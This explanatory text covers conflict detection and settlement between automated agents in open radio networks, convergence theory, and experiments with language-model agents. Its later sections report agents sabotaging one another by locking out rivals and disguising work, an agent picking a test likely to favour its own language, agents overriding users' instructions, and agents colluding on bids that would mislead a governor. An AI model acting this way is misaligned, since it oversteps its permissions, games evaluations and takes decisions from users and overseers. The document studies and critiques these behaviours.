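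Keeping to separate files avoids many conflicts, but an agent can still rely on outdated information about another agent's part. Lyu and colleagues recorded an example in which two agents managed a group of online services. One had to repair every service running a faulty software version. The other had to create a trial copy of one of those services, to be released to a few customers first. The first agent listed the faulty services before the copy existed. The second read the service's version before the repair and built the copy with that version. The agents never changed the same item, and both reported success, but the faulty copy remained and was set to receive customers at the next release.

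## How are conflicts between agents detected and settled?

Two agents with different goals can conflict even when their information is up to date and locks are well placed. In a mobile network, an agent responsible for coverage may request more transmission power from a mast while an agent responsible for the electricity bill requests less. Both may have accurate information about the network, but the mast can use only one power level.

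Mobile networks are a good place to study conflicts between agents because their operators have long used separate automatic functions to adjust the same base stations. O-RAN, a set of open standards for the radio part of these networks, makes conflicts more likely by letting operators combine control programs from different vendors. These programs, called xApps, run on a shared controller, and each pursues its own objective and can make a new decision every 10 milliseconds to one second.

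### Three kinds of conflict

*On the Necessity and Design of Coordination Mechanism for Cognitive Autonomous Networks* (Banerjee, Mwanje and Carle, 2020) distinguishes conflicts over settings, measurements and characteristics of the network, which include hidden dependencies. The coverage and energy agents conflict over settings, the simplest kind, because they would choose different values for the same setting.

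In a measurement conflict, one agent's action distorts what another is measuring. Suppose a handover agent changes the point at which moving phones switch from one mast to the next, then counts dropped calls for ten minutes to see whether the change helped. If another agent tilts the antenna during those ten minutes, the count reflects both changes. The handover agent may then keep a bad setting because the tilt reduced dropped calls.

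Agents that never change the same setting can still affect each other through a hidden dependency. If an energy agent puts a mast to sleep at night, nearby phones connect to the next mast and its load rises. An agent that has to keep video running smoothly there may then miss its target and be unable to find the cause in its own records.

The O-RAN specifications call a conflict direct if it is over the same setting. They call other conflicts indirect or implicit, depending on how obvious the connection is, but researchers define these two terms differently. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025) calls a conflict indirect if the xApps change different settings to improve the same measure of performance, and implicit if they change different settings to improve different measures. In *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026), a conflict is implicit if the setting has no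 explicit link to the measure it disturbs.

### Finding conflicts before and after the action

A governor can detect a conflict over the same setting before it does any harm, if every request passes through the governor. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) describes a controller that groups requests by mast, setting and control cycle, and reports a conflict if a group contains incompatible requests from different xApps. A governor also has to compare new requests with earlier ones that are still in force, because the energy agent might ask for less power a minute after the coverage agent asked for more.

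To prevent a measurement conflict, the governor would need a record of which agent is measuring what, and for how long. It could then delay the antenna tilt until the ten-minute count was finished. If it detected the tilt only afterward, it could at least instruct the handover agent to discard the count.

Hidden dependencies often become apparent only after an agent has acted. The controller that Wadud and colleagues use keeps tables of which settings affect which measures, which xApp is responsible for each measure, and which settings have changed recently. When a measure gets worse, the controller can search these tables for a cause. It classifies the conflict as indirect if the tables link the measure to the change, and as implicit if they don't. The search can identify the wrong agent, since video may stutter because a mast entered sleep mode or because a football match has just ended.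 But once engineers confirm a link and add it to the tables, the governor can check for that conflict in advance.

Operators can also test for conflicts before they install an xApp. Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, build on PACIFISTA, a framework that runs each xApp alone in a test environment, records its behaviour and compares the records. They tried this with two xApps that control how much radio capacity each group of users gets, one to save energy and the other to maximise throughput. On a scale from 0 to 1, the capacity levels the xApps chose differed by 0.99, so their usual choices hardly overlapped. The resulting throughput differed by only 0.34, which Brach del Prever and colleagues attribute to the radio conditions and traffic in the test. A severe conflict over a setting can therefore have a much smaller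 effect on the throughput users get.

The same records help predict what happens when both xApps run together without a settlement rule. Each new request overrides the last, so the xApp that sends requests more often controls the setting for more of the time. If the energy xApp acts every 2 seconds and the throughput xApp every 10, the prediction weights them in proportion to 1/2 and 1/10, or about 83% and 17%. In all three combinations of intervals tested, measured throughput differed from the prediction by at most 0.17 on the same scale. Capacity differed by up to 0.45. The energy xApp lowers capacity in small steps and guarantees users enough capacity for their requests, so the network seldom reached the low levels predicted.

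Without a settlement rule, a vendor could win conflicts just by making its xApp send requests more often. Even if two xApps send requests equally often, one that always sends its request just after the other will keep its setting in force almost all the time.

An older line of research removes conflicts at the design stage. *Multiagent Conflict Resolution for a Specification Network of Discrete-Event Coordinating Agents* (Pham and Seow, 2014) defines a conflict as a situation in which some agents' actions can permanently prevent others from reaching their goals. In its factory example, two production agents each need the same two pieces of equipment, and only one agent can use each piece at a time. If each agent takes a different piece, both could wait forever for the other piece. The method calculates in advance which actions could lead to such dead ends and gives each agent an extra module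 that avoids them. This requires a complete description of what every agent can do, which an engineer can write for a factory machine but could hardly write for a language model.

### Four ways to settle a conflict

Suppose agents A and B share a power level p, which can be anything from 0 to 10. A gains p and B gains 10 − p. If they can't agree, A gets 2 and B gets 0, perhaps because they keep overriding each other and the mast performs badly. Different settlement rules give these results:

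| Rule | Power level | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | unstable | 2 | 0 |
| Priority for A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Priority for B | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Locks of equal length, in turn | 10, then 0 | 5 on average | 5 on average |
| Greatest total benefit | any | p | 10 − p |
| Nash bargaining | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Fixed priority is quick and predictable, and it suits cases where one goal clearly matters more, such as when emergency calls compete with video. But it ignores how much the other agent loses. A would get the last unit of power even if that unit were almost worthless to A and very valuable to B.

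After one agent changes a setting, a lock prevents other agents from changing it for a set time. This also helps with measurement conflicts, because the handover agent can finish its count undisturbed. In our example, whichever agent acts first gets its preferred power setting until the lock expires. Taking turns gives each agent an average gain of 5, but the mast's power swings between its extremes, and phone users might well prefer a steady compromise.

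Under arbitration by total benefit, the arbiter chooses the power level with the largest sum of gains. Here A gains p and B gains 10 − p, so the sum is 10 at every level and the rule gives the arbiter no basis for choosing. When the sums differ, the choice depends on how the operator converts one agent's gains into the other's. If each unit of B's gain counted ten times as much as a unit of A's, the total would be p + 10(10 − p) = 100 − 9p, and the arbiter would set the power to 0.

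The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, compares each agent's gain with what it would get without an agreement. It then maximises the product of the two improvements:

(p − 2)(10 − p) = −p² + 12p − 20

The derivative is −2p + 12, which is zero at p = 6. A then gets 6 and B gets 4, so each is 4 better off than without an agreement. The product is 16 at p = 6, compared with 15 at p = 5 or p = 7, and 0 at p = 10.

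Unlike arbitration by total benefit, Nash bargaining doesn't require the agents' gains to be measured on a common scale. If each unit of B's gain counted ten times as much, every product would be ten times larger, and 6 would still be the best level. However, the rule depends on what each agent would get if they didn't agree. Banerjee and colleagues leave out these fallbacks and multiply the outcomes themselves. In our example, that would mean maximising p(10 − p), which gives 5, so A would lose the advantage of its better fallback.

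### When agents exaggerate

Agents can't influence fixed priority by exaggerating their gains, because it doesn't depend on what they report. But an agent that can set its own priority can exaggerate that instead, like the retailer's agent that marked every order as critical. Locks don't require honest reports either, but an agent can keep requesting changes it doesn't need to hold on to the lock.

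Arbitration by total benefit is easy to exploit if it relies on what the agents report. If B doubles its reported gains, the total becomes p + 2(10 − p) = 20 − p, which is highest at p = 0. The arbiter then sets the power to 0, and B gets all of the benefit. Even a slight exaggeration would be enough here, because honest reports give a total of 10 at every power setting.

In Nash bargaining, an agent can shift the result in its favor by exaggerating its fallback, which is what it would get without an agreement, but not by exaggerating all its gains by the same factor. If A claims a fallback of 6, the product becomes (p − 6)(10 − p), and the power level rises from 6 to 8. If B instead claims a fallback of 4, the level falls to 4. If A claims 7 and B claims 5, no level satisfies both, and they get their real fallbacks of 2 and 0.

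A governor can avoid this problem by measuring the gains itself, as it can with throughput or power consumption. This is harder when vendors build agents for purposes that the operator can't fully observe. *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Nash Equilibria with Black-Box Utilities* (2025) points out that conventional methods for such problems assume a central optimiser knows every player's utility, a number for how good each outcome is for that player. No xApp in the O-RAN experiments below misreports its gains, so the experiments can't show how well the rules would work if one did.

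### Bargaining over an antenna

Banerjee and colleagues used game theory to argue that automatic network functions need a coordinator. Each of two functions can insist on its preferred setting or give way. They assume that a function does best if it alone insists, next best if both give way, worse if both insist, and worst if it alone gives way. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each function does better by insisting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both insist than if both give way. The argument depends on the assumed order of outcomes, and a function might give way if the setting had little effect on its performance.

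*Direct-Conflict Resolution in Intent-Driven Autonomous Networks* (Cinemre, Mehmood and colleagues, 2024) compares four bargaining rules in a simulated emergency where an earthquake has disabled two of three mobile sites. One intent is to restore coverage for 80 people who need to call and text, most of them at the edge of the remaining site's range or beyond it. The other is to provide good video for 20 people near the disaster coordination centre. The software can tilt the antenna by 0 to 15 degrees, and in this simulation higher values favour the callers and lower values favour the video users.

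Cinemre and colleagues measured signal quality for both groups at each tilt, rescaled it so that each group's worst result was 0 and its best was 1, and then applied the four rules. The weighted Nash rule gives one side more influence, here 80% for the callers. In our power example, a weight of 80% for A would raise the level from 6 to 8.4. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained, and the entropy rule is meant to spread a given total gain as evenly as possible.

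| Rule | Antenna tilt | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1.5° | 0.83 |
| Weighted Nash | 9.2° | 0.70 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 8.3° | 0.99 |
| Entropy | 2° | 0.77 |

The fairness score is Jain's index. For two groups with results x and y, it equals (x + y)² / 2(x² + y²), which is 1 if they get the same and 0.5 if one gets everything. Cinemre and colleagues conclude that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is the most equitable under these conditions, but the choice of index almost guaranteed this. Since both groups' results run from 0 to 1, giving each the same fraction of its possible gain means giving them equal results, and equal results get the highest score.

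The index also ignores how good the results are. Two groups with 0.1 each get a perfect score, while groups with 0.9 and 0.6 get about 0.96. After an earthquake, an operator would surely prefer the higher numbers, and might not want to treat emergency calls and video streaming equally at all. The more useful finding is probably that reasonable rules can recommend tilts as different as 1.5 and 9.2 degrees. An operator therefore has to decide what counts as a fair settlement before choosing a rule.

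### Experiments in open radio networks

Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, tested fixed priority with real radio signals and three phones. The network had two slices, which are separate shares of its capacity. One xApp favoured slice A, while the other always split the capacity equally. With one phone on each slice, both xApps gave each slice 50%. When the third phone joined slice A, the first xApp's formula gave that slice about 58%, which conflicted with the second xApp's 50%.

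Without a settlement rule, the xApps kept replacing each other's settings. In one run, a phone's download speed swung between about 10 and 24 megabits per second. Under the rule tested, the controller rejected the equal-split xApp's requests whenever they conflicted with the other xApp's. Over ten runs with this rule and ten without, the average standard deviation of the speed fell by 78%, from 2.96 to 0.65 megabits per second. Average speed rose slightly, from 14.2 to 15.1, but it varied so much between runs that this may be chance. The experiment is good evidence that a simple rule can stop two xApps from disturbing each other, but it can't show whether the rule favored the right xApp.

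Wadud and colleagues examined whether a controller needs to intervene in every conflict. In their simulation of 13 base stations and 117 devices, a coverage xApp and an energy xApp request opposing changes to transmission power. The controller predicts the weakest signal after both changes and compares it with the operator's minimum of −95 dBm (values closer to zero mean a stronger signal). About 95% of its past predictions were accurate to within 3.36 dB.

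Suppose one xApp asks for 1 dB more power and the other for 1 dB less, so the predicted signal equals the current one:

- At −90 dBm, the signal would stay above the minimum even if the prediction were 3.36 dB too high. The controller lets both requests through.
- At −102 dBm, it would be too weak even if the prediction were 3.36 dB too low. The controller blocks the power cut.
- At −95 dBm, it could go either way. The controller holds back the power cut and waits half a second for the next measurement. It can do this twice before it has to intervene.

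The delay works like a very short lock on the risky request alone. When the controller intervenes, it permits as much of the power cut as the minimum allows. At −92.5 dBm, for example, it would permit 14% of the cut.

| Method | Throughput (Mbit/s) | Energy (J) | Decisions with signal below minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 68.4 | 4,513 | 92.8% |
| Priority for coverage | 76.8 | 4,426 | 78.5% |
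| Tolerate, delay or intervene | 80.2 | 4,396 | 58.2% |

These figures are averages over 20 simulated runs. Both rules clearly did better than no rule, although the signal was still too weak in most decisions. The controller did better on signal strength than fixed priority, which is puzzling because fixed priority blocked every conflicting power cut. The controller let some through, which should, if anything, have left the signal weaker.

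Wadud and colleagues also report 30% fewer interventions than with fixed priority. In the run they selected to illustrate this, fixed priority intervened in all 400 conflicts, while the controller intervened in 280, delayed 101 and tolerated 19. If delays count as interventions, the reduction is only 4.75%. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026), another simulation by the same team, also accounts for the cost of intervening. Over 30 runs with four xApps, the system delayed 66.8% of conflicts, intervened in 19.8% and tolerated 13.4%. The net benefit per intervention was 3.9 times that of always intervening. However, this average can rise just because the system skips less valuable interventions, so it doesn't show how much the network improved overall.

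Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026), in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, tested arbitration by total benefit. In their simulation, an energy xApp requests that a mast transmit at 10 milliwatts and a coverage xApp requests about 40 watts. The arbiter calculates throughput minus w times power for each of 21 power levels across this range. The operator chooses w to set how much energy matters. A digital twin, a simulated copy of the network, predicts the throughput.

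The twin may become inaccurate as the real network changes, so the arbiter keeps a running average of the twin's prediction errors, giving the newest error a weight of 30%. If the average reaches 1, the arbiter stops following the twin and uses the power level that has worked best so far. For example, if the error jumps from 0 to 2 and stays there, the average is 0.6 after one step and 1.02 after two, so the arbiter switches at its next decision.

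Almohammedi and colleagues measured how much benefit each method lost compared with the best possible choice, on a scale from 0 for the best choice to 1 for the worst. Over 20 runs with different values of w and different degrees of error in the twin, their arbiter averaged 0.017, while an arbiter that always relied on the twin averaged 0.159. Always favouring the energy xApp scored 0.046, which was better than always relying on a faulty twin. Always favouring the coverage xApp scored 0.665, which shows how much fixed priority depends on choosing the right agent.

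The advantage was largest when the twin's assumption about neighbouring masts was off by 10 dB. In one such test, the arbiter that treated the twin as accurate lost 11.19 units of benefit, while the new one lost 0.55. But the tests favoured the new arbiter. The twin was always accurate during the first ten steps, so the arbiter had found a good power level before the errors began. The researchers also tried five error thresholds and chose the one that did best in the evaluation runs, so the results are probably a little better than new runs would produce.

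*xTRUCE* (2026) proposes an arbiter that combines hard constraints with objectives that the operator ranks by importance. A lower-ranked objective affects the decision only when the higher-ranked ones leave more than one option. If the arbiter can't finish its calculation in time, it uses a default action. Bargaining may be harder to scale, since *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* describes game-theoretic methods as complex in large systems.

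### Three agents, three languages

Language-model agents can negotiate in ordinary language, so they might settle conflicts without a rule. Anthropic tested this in the experiment where three agents had to migrate the same program to different programming languages. The agents were copies of one model, and at first none knew about the others. Each could change the program on a shared machine, and Anthropic watched them for four hours. It ran 120 such episodes for each model and sorted the outcomes into four groups:

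- Force: one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent refused to continue.
- Truce: all the agents agreed on a solution, for example to stop work.
- Not settled: the conflict continued until the end.

With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another by shutting down rival programs, blocking access and disguising their own work. With the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or remained unsettled. Agents using newer models mostly settled their conflicts within two hours, and those using Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of episodes.

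That figure describes only how the episodes ended. In some of them, a Mythos 5 agent locked the others out before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. On a real company's server, even a brief lockout could interrupt a service or destroy work before the agents reached a truce.

The experiment also can't show whether agents from different developers would reach truces as often. Copies of one model may understand each other more easily, but similarity doesn't guarantee cooperation. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma run by Anthropic, the agents could communicate, but they all chose the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same time, which lowered their rewards.

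In many truces, the agents removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked a human to decide. This seems like the best available outcome, because the three instructions were incompatible and the agents had no authority to choose between their users.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, however, the agents made the choice themselves by holding a contest to see which version of the program performed best. The agent assigned to Rust, a language known for speed, had looked for a test that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and had warned itself in its reasoning not to be seen as "metric shopping". The agents assigned to Go and TypeScript lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

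With one shared program, at least two users had to be disappointed. The problem is that the agents decided which two, using a criterion that none of the users had chosen. A user might have asked for Go because the company's programmers know it, and a speed test would not account for that. The Rust agent's choice of test also resembles the exaggerated claims in the bargaining example, although the agent didn't have to lie about any result because it could influence what counted as a gain. A monitor that only checked whether the conflict had ended would have recorded a success.

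A lock that let only one agent at a time replace the program might have prevented most of this. The governor could then have refused the other two agents at their first attempt and asked the users which language they wanted. Anthropic didn't test such a rule. It would also have needed an enforcement point that the agents couldn't alter, since they had enough control over the shared machine to remove one another's access.

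## When do agents that keep adjusting to one another settle down?

Suppose four agents run their jobs on server A while an identical server, B, is empty. Each server takes n minutes per job when n agents use it, so every agent waits 4 minutes. Each agent sees that a single job on B would take 1 minute, so all four move there. They still wait 4 minutes each, but now A is empty, so they all move back. The four could keep switching forever, even though each agent reads the loads correctly and makes a sensible choice.

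The agents settle if they move one at a time. The first to leave A for B cuts its wait from 4 minutes to 1, and the second cuts its wait from 3 minutes to 2. A third would wait 3 minutes on B instead of 2 on A, so it stays. The agents have now converged, meaning that they have stopped adjusting to one another.

### A number that falls with every move

In 1973 the game theorist Robert Rosenthal proved that games of this kind always have an equilibrium. His proof uses a number called the potential. To calculate it, imagine that the agents on each server had joined one after another, and add up the waits they would have met on joining:

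| Agents on A and B | Potential | Time saved by the last move |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 | – |
| 3 and 1 | (1 + 2 + 3) + 1 = 7 | 3 minutes |
| 2 and 2 | (1 + 2) + (1 + 2) = 6 | 1 minute |

The potential falls by exactly the time the moving agent saves. The agents have a finite number of possible arrangements, and each selfish move takes them to one with a lower potential, so the moves must eventually stop at an arrangement where no agent can save time by moving alone. For two identical queues, *A Framework for Exploring Social Interactions in Multiagent Decision-Making for Two-Queue Systems* (2026) shows that the moves stop exactly when the queue lengths differ by at most one.

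A game with such a number is a potential game, and the guarantee holds only if the agents move one at a time. When all four move together, each expects to save 3 minutes, but the potential stays at 10. The guarantee also doesn't cover how many moves the agents will need, and *Dynamics and Equilibria* (2026), a set of lecture slides, warns that convergence can be slow. Rosenthal's formula also assumes that every agent adds the same load. It doesn't work in general when jobs differ in size, although agents that move one at a time still settle if the servers are identical.

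A governor could make the agents take turns by letting only one move at a time. It could also tell each agent to move with a certain probability. If each of the four agents moves with probability one half, exactly two will move in 6 out of 16 cases, and otherwise they can try again.

### Coordination by price

Taking turns is slow when there are thousands of agents. A governor can instead let them all respond at once to a price, a method engineers call dual decomposition. Here the price, which doesn't have to be real money, only signals how scarce the resource is. The next section covers prices meant to change what agents want.

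Suppose two agents share 10 units of computing capacity. The first gets a benefit of ln x from x units and the second gets 3 ln x, so each additional unit is worth less than the one before. At a price of p per unit, each agent requests the amount that maximises its benefit minus its cost. The first agent's benefit rises at a rate of 1/x per unit, so it stops where 1/x = p and requests 1/p units. The second requests 3/p, so total demand is 4/p.

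The governor compares demand with capacity and changes the price:

new price = p + s × (4/p − 10)

Here s is the step size, which determines how strongly the governor reacts. The price settles at 0.4, where 4/p = 10, and the agents get 2.5 and 7.5 units. This division also gives the greatest total benefit, because one more unit would be worth the same to both agents. The governor reaches it without using any information about either agent's benefit.

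Whether the price ever gets there depends on the step size. Starting from a price of 1, two different step sizes give these results:

| Adjustments made | Price with s = 0.04 | Price with s = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

Near 0.4, raising the price by a small amount e cuts demand by about 25e, since 4/0.4² = 25. One adjustment therefore turns an error of e into an error of about (1 − 25s)e. The error shrinks only if 1 − 25s lies between −1 and 1, so the step size s must be between 0 and 0.08. With s = 0.04 the factor is zero, which is why the price settles quickly. With s = 0.09 it is −1.25, so each adjustment moves the price to the other side of 0.4 and makes a small error a quarter larger.

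The errors in this example eventually stop growing. With s = 0.09, the price ends up alternating between 0.3 and 0.6, and demand between 13.3 and 6.7 units. Average demand is exactly 10, so an operator who looked only at averages would think the scheme was working perfectly. Larger steps can make the swings irregular, and with steps of 0.16 or more the price can reach zero, where these agents would want unlimited capacity.

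The step-size limit of 0.08 applies only to these two agents. With ten times as many agents and ten times the capacity, demand would react ten times as strongly to the price, and the limit would fall to 0.008. A step size that works in a small pilot could therefore cause swings in the full system. Demand can also exceed capacity while the price is settling, so the governor still needs a hard cap at the enforcement point.

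### Averaging towards agreement

Agents sometimes have to agree on a number, such as a forecast of tomorrow's demand, without a central component that collects everyone's estimates. In the standard method, each agent repeatedly moves its estimate towards those of its neighbours, the agents it can communicate with:

new xᵢ = xᵢ + ε × (sum of xⱼ − xᵢ over all neighbours j)

Suppose three agents are connected in a line, with estimates of 2, 4 and 12, and ε is 0.25. The middle agent's neighbours are 2 below it and 8 above it, so it moves up by 0.25 × (−2 + 8) = 1.5. After one round the estimates are 2.5, 5.5 and 10, and after two they are 3.25, 5.88 and 8.88. The total stays at 18, and the estimates approach the average, 6.

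*Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) gives a general theory of such methods. If communication goes both ways, the network must be connected, meaning that a chain of links joins any two agents, or separate groups will settle on separate numbers. If some links go only one way, information must still be able to travel from every agent to every other. The agents reach the exact average only if each one also listens to as many agents as listen to it, a condition set out in *Synchronization in complex networks* (2008).

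The step size ε also matters. A value below 1 divided by the largest number of neighbours any agent has is always safe. The middle agent has two neighbours, so any value below 0.5 works. The exact limit for this line is 2/3, and above it the estimates usually keep moving apart.

### Why delay causes swings

Suppose the governor in the price example receives its demand figures one round late. It raises the price, but the next report still shows the demand from before the increase, so it raises the price again. By the time it sees the effect of the first increase, the price is too high. Near 0.4, the error now follows this rule:

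next error = current error − 25s × previous error

With a delay of one round, the error shrinks only if 25s is below 1, which halves the limit on the step size s from 0.08 to 0.04. The step size that settled fastest without delay is now at the limit, where small errors neither grow nor die out. With a delay of two rounds, the limit falls to about 0.025.

Delay affects averaging in a similar way. Olfati-Saber and Murray, in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays*, analysed agents that adjust continuously and receive each other's estimates after a delay τ. If the network is fixed and connected, communication goes both ways, and every link has the same delay, the agents converge when

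τ < π/(2λ)

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix, a table that records who is connected to whom. At the limit itself the estimates oscillate indefinitely, as *Modeling and optimizing a distributed power network* (2013) notes.

More links make agreement faster but reduce the delay the agents can tolerate. If ten agents are all connected to one another, λ is 10 and the delay limit is about 0.16 time units. If they form a ring, λ is 4 and the limit is about 0.39. One unit is the time an agent needs to close about 63% of the gap to a single neighbour that stays still. Without delay, the fully connected agents converge about 26 times as fast as the ring. A company that connects all its agents to speed up agreement may therefore need faster communication too.

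Engineers have three common ways to prevent such swings:

- A cooling-off period makes an agent wait after a change until the effect appears in its measurements. If the price governor has a one-round delay but changes the price only every second round, it always sees the result of its last change. The limit returns to 0.08, but each adjustment takes twice as long.
- A dead band is a range in which an agent doesn't react. The governor might leave the price alone while demand is between 9 and 10 units. This prevents constant small corrections but can leave a tenth of the capacity unused. It wouldn't stop the swings between 13.3 and 6.7 units, because demand jumps over the band each time.
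- Loops that affect each other can run at different speeds. If agents need a minute to shift their work after a price change, the governor might change the price every five minutes, and another program might add servers once a day. Each slower loop then reacts to a settled result instead of a temporary one.

Demirel and colleagues use a waiting period in their procedure for relaxing network limits, and a form of dead band for its alerts. All three methods slow a system's response to a real emergency, so they shouldn't apply to hard limits or emergency stops.

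### Language-model agents don't follow the theory's rules

The theorems above assume that each agent follows a known rule. Language-model agents choose their own responses, and in experiments they depart from the theory in several ways.

Agents often act at the same time and on the same information. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, had 18 agents using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, choose between two identical routes for 40 rounds. Each agent paid 10n + 210, where n was the number of agents on its route. In equilibrium, nine agents take each route and everyone pays 300. When agents received full transcripts of the earlier rounds, about 15% of them took the less popular route in a typical round. When they received a summary instead, about 40% did.

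The large swings resemble those of the four agents and two servers. In one example, 13 agents chose the lower route in the first round, 17 chose the upper route in the second, and 14 chose the lower route in the third. Over all rounds, the agents with full transcripts divided almost evenly between the routes, so averages would again not have shown the swings. Goodyear and colleagues suggest that agents with long transcripts tend to consider only the latest round. They also point out that best responses converge in potential games, but that result holds when agents move one at a time, and their agents all chose at once.

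*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested whether agents could share a limited resource without communicating. In each round, four agents decided whether to request a unit when only two were available. Agents using smaller models overloaded the system in 53.8% of rounds, and those using larger models did so in 72.5%. If each agent had tossed a coin, they would have overloaded it in only 31.25%. Mori and Johnson conclude that similar reasoning makes the agents act together, and that unpredictability can be a safety mechanism.

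The coin is a demanding standard, however, because the scoring encouraged agents to make requests. An agent that stayed away scored a point only if all three others made a request. If each agent made requests at random, with the probability that made requesting and staying away score equally well, overload would occur in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models therefore behaved much as selfish agents should under these rules, and only the larger models did clearly worse. Mori and Johnson also acknowledge that the runs with large and small models may have differed in other ways, such as the personalities in the prompts.

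Using models from several developers may not break this pattern. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash agents tried to form shared conventions, and the researchers then gave 240 of those decisions to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini in 95.4% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 94.2%, compared with 10% by chance. The task may have made one option obvious, so this doesn't show that the models agree as often elsewhere. But it is a reason to test whether different models behave differently before relying on them to do so.

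Agents also don't always take a price as given. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) uses a related scheme in which agents bid for shares of a resource. Each agent gets a share in proportion to its bid, and the total of the bids sets the price. Agents that ignore their own influence on the price reach the best total benefit, while those that take it into account may reach as little as three quarters of that.

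The agents' behaviour depended on their prompts. When told to maximise their profit in the current round, they converged to the equilibrium. When told to maximise it over many rounds, they changed their bids very slowly, and the result depended on where they started. When the prompt didn't mention how long the game would last, they seemed to switch at random between these two approaches, and the bidding became unstable.

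Two agents lowered their bids when given a hint that everyone would save money if they all bid less. If both go from 0.5 to 0.1, each still gets half the resource, and its profit rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Yao and colleagues describe this as cooperation that maximises social welfare, but they measure only the agents' welfare. The low bids would mislead a governor that uses the price to decide when to add capacity, because they would make a scarce resource look plentiful.

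When agents average their opinions, they also bring in preferences that the averaging rule leaves out. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents discuss topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. The prompts told each agent how much weight to give its own opinion, and another model scored every message from "against" to "for". Disagreement halved about as quickly as averaging theory predicts from the network, but the final opinion was often not the weighted average of the starting opinions. The theory correctly predicted whether agents would end up for, neutral or against in only 32% of cases, about the same as guessing. The agents tended to become more negative about Bitcoin and more positive about veganism, whatever most of them thought at first.

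So an operator could use the theory to estimate how long a discussion will take, but not what the agents will decide. The models' preferences may matter less when agents average measurements, but a short program could do that averaging without a language model.

### Agents that fail to agree

Language-model agents sometimes fail to agree even when they have no reason to prefer one answer over another. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on one number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number, and any of these starting numbers was acceptable. In each round the agents exchanged proposals and reasons, then voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if two thirds of the agents voted to stop within 50 rounds and all of them held the same number at that point, provided it was one of the starting numbers.

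Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded, although none included a malicious agent. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. In most failed runs, the agents stalled or ran out of time. Merely mentioning that malicious agents might be present reduced Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Both models tested, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, are small open models, so stronger ones may do better.

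A simple filter can help. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, gave a similar task to 15 honest agents and various numbers of malicious ones. Classical theory says that a suitable method can guarantee agreement among N agents as long as fewer than a third of them are malicious. Agents that followed only their prompts often failed within that limit. The filter removed the six highest and six lowest proposals before each agent saw them, leaving only a few from the middle:

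| Malicious agents | Agreement without filter | Agreement with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The improvement is large, but each figure comes from only ten trials with a very small model. The test also favored the filter because the malicious agents proposed extreme values. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer attacker could propose values within the honest agents' range.

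### A stable state can be a bad one

Convergence only means that the agents have stopped changing their choices. The earlier example with a shared server and private servers that take 4.5 minutes is also a potential game. As the number of agents on the shared server rises from two to three to four, the potential falls from 12 to 10.5 to 10, even though total waiting time rises. The agents therefore reliably converge to the worst of these three arrangements. The price of anarchy measures how much longer their total waiting time is than in the best possible arrangement.

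Goodyear and colleagues found the same problem when they added a shortcut between the two routes, as in Braess's paradox. At equilibrium, all 18 agents take the shortcut and pay 360 each, compared with 300 when there is no shortcut. The agents came closest to this equilibrium when they received a summary of their own past choices and how much they could have saved by choosing better, with an average of 17.7 taking the shortcut. Agents with full transcripts used it less and generally paid less. The kind of summary that had reduced swings between two routes therefore made agents worse off when the shortcut was available.

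A group can also agree quickly because its members ignore what only some of them know. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates, X and Y. All four know the same three facts in favour of X, and each also knows a different fact in favour of Y. Each agent prefers X because it knows three reasons for X and only one for Y. If they average their opinions, they immediately agree on X, even though their combined facts give three reasons for X and four for Y.

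In Anthropic's experiment that split facts among agents, described earlier, groups of every model except Mythos 5 usually chose wrongly, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. So the models could judge the evidence, but the groups failed to pool it. Anthropic compares this with human groups, in which people either don't mention facts that only they know or don't insist on them once the others seem to agree.

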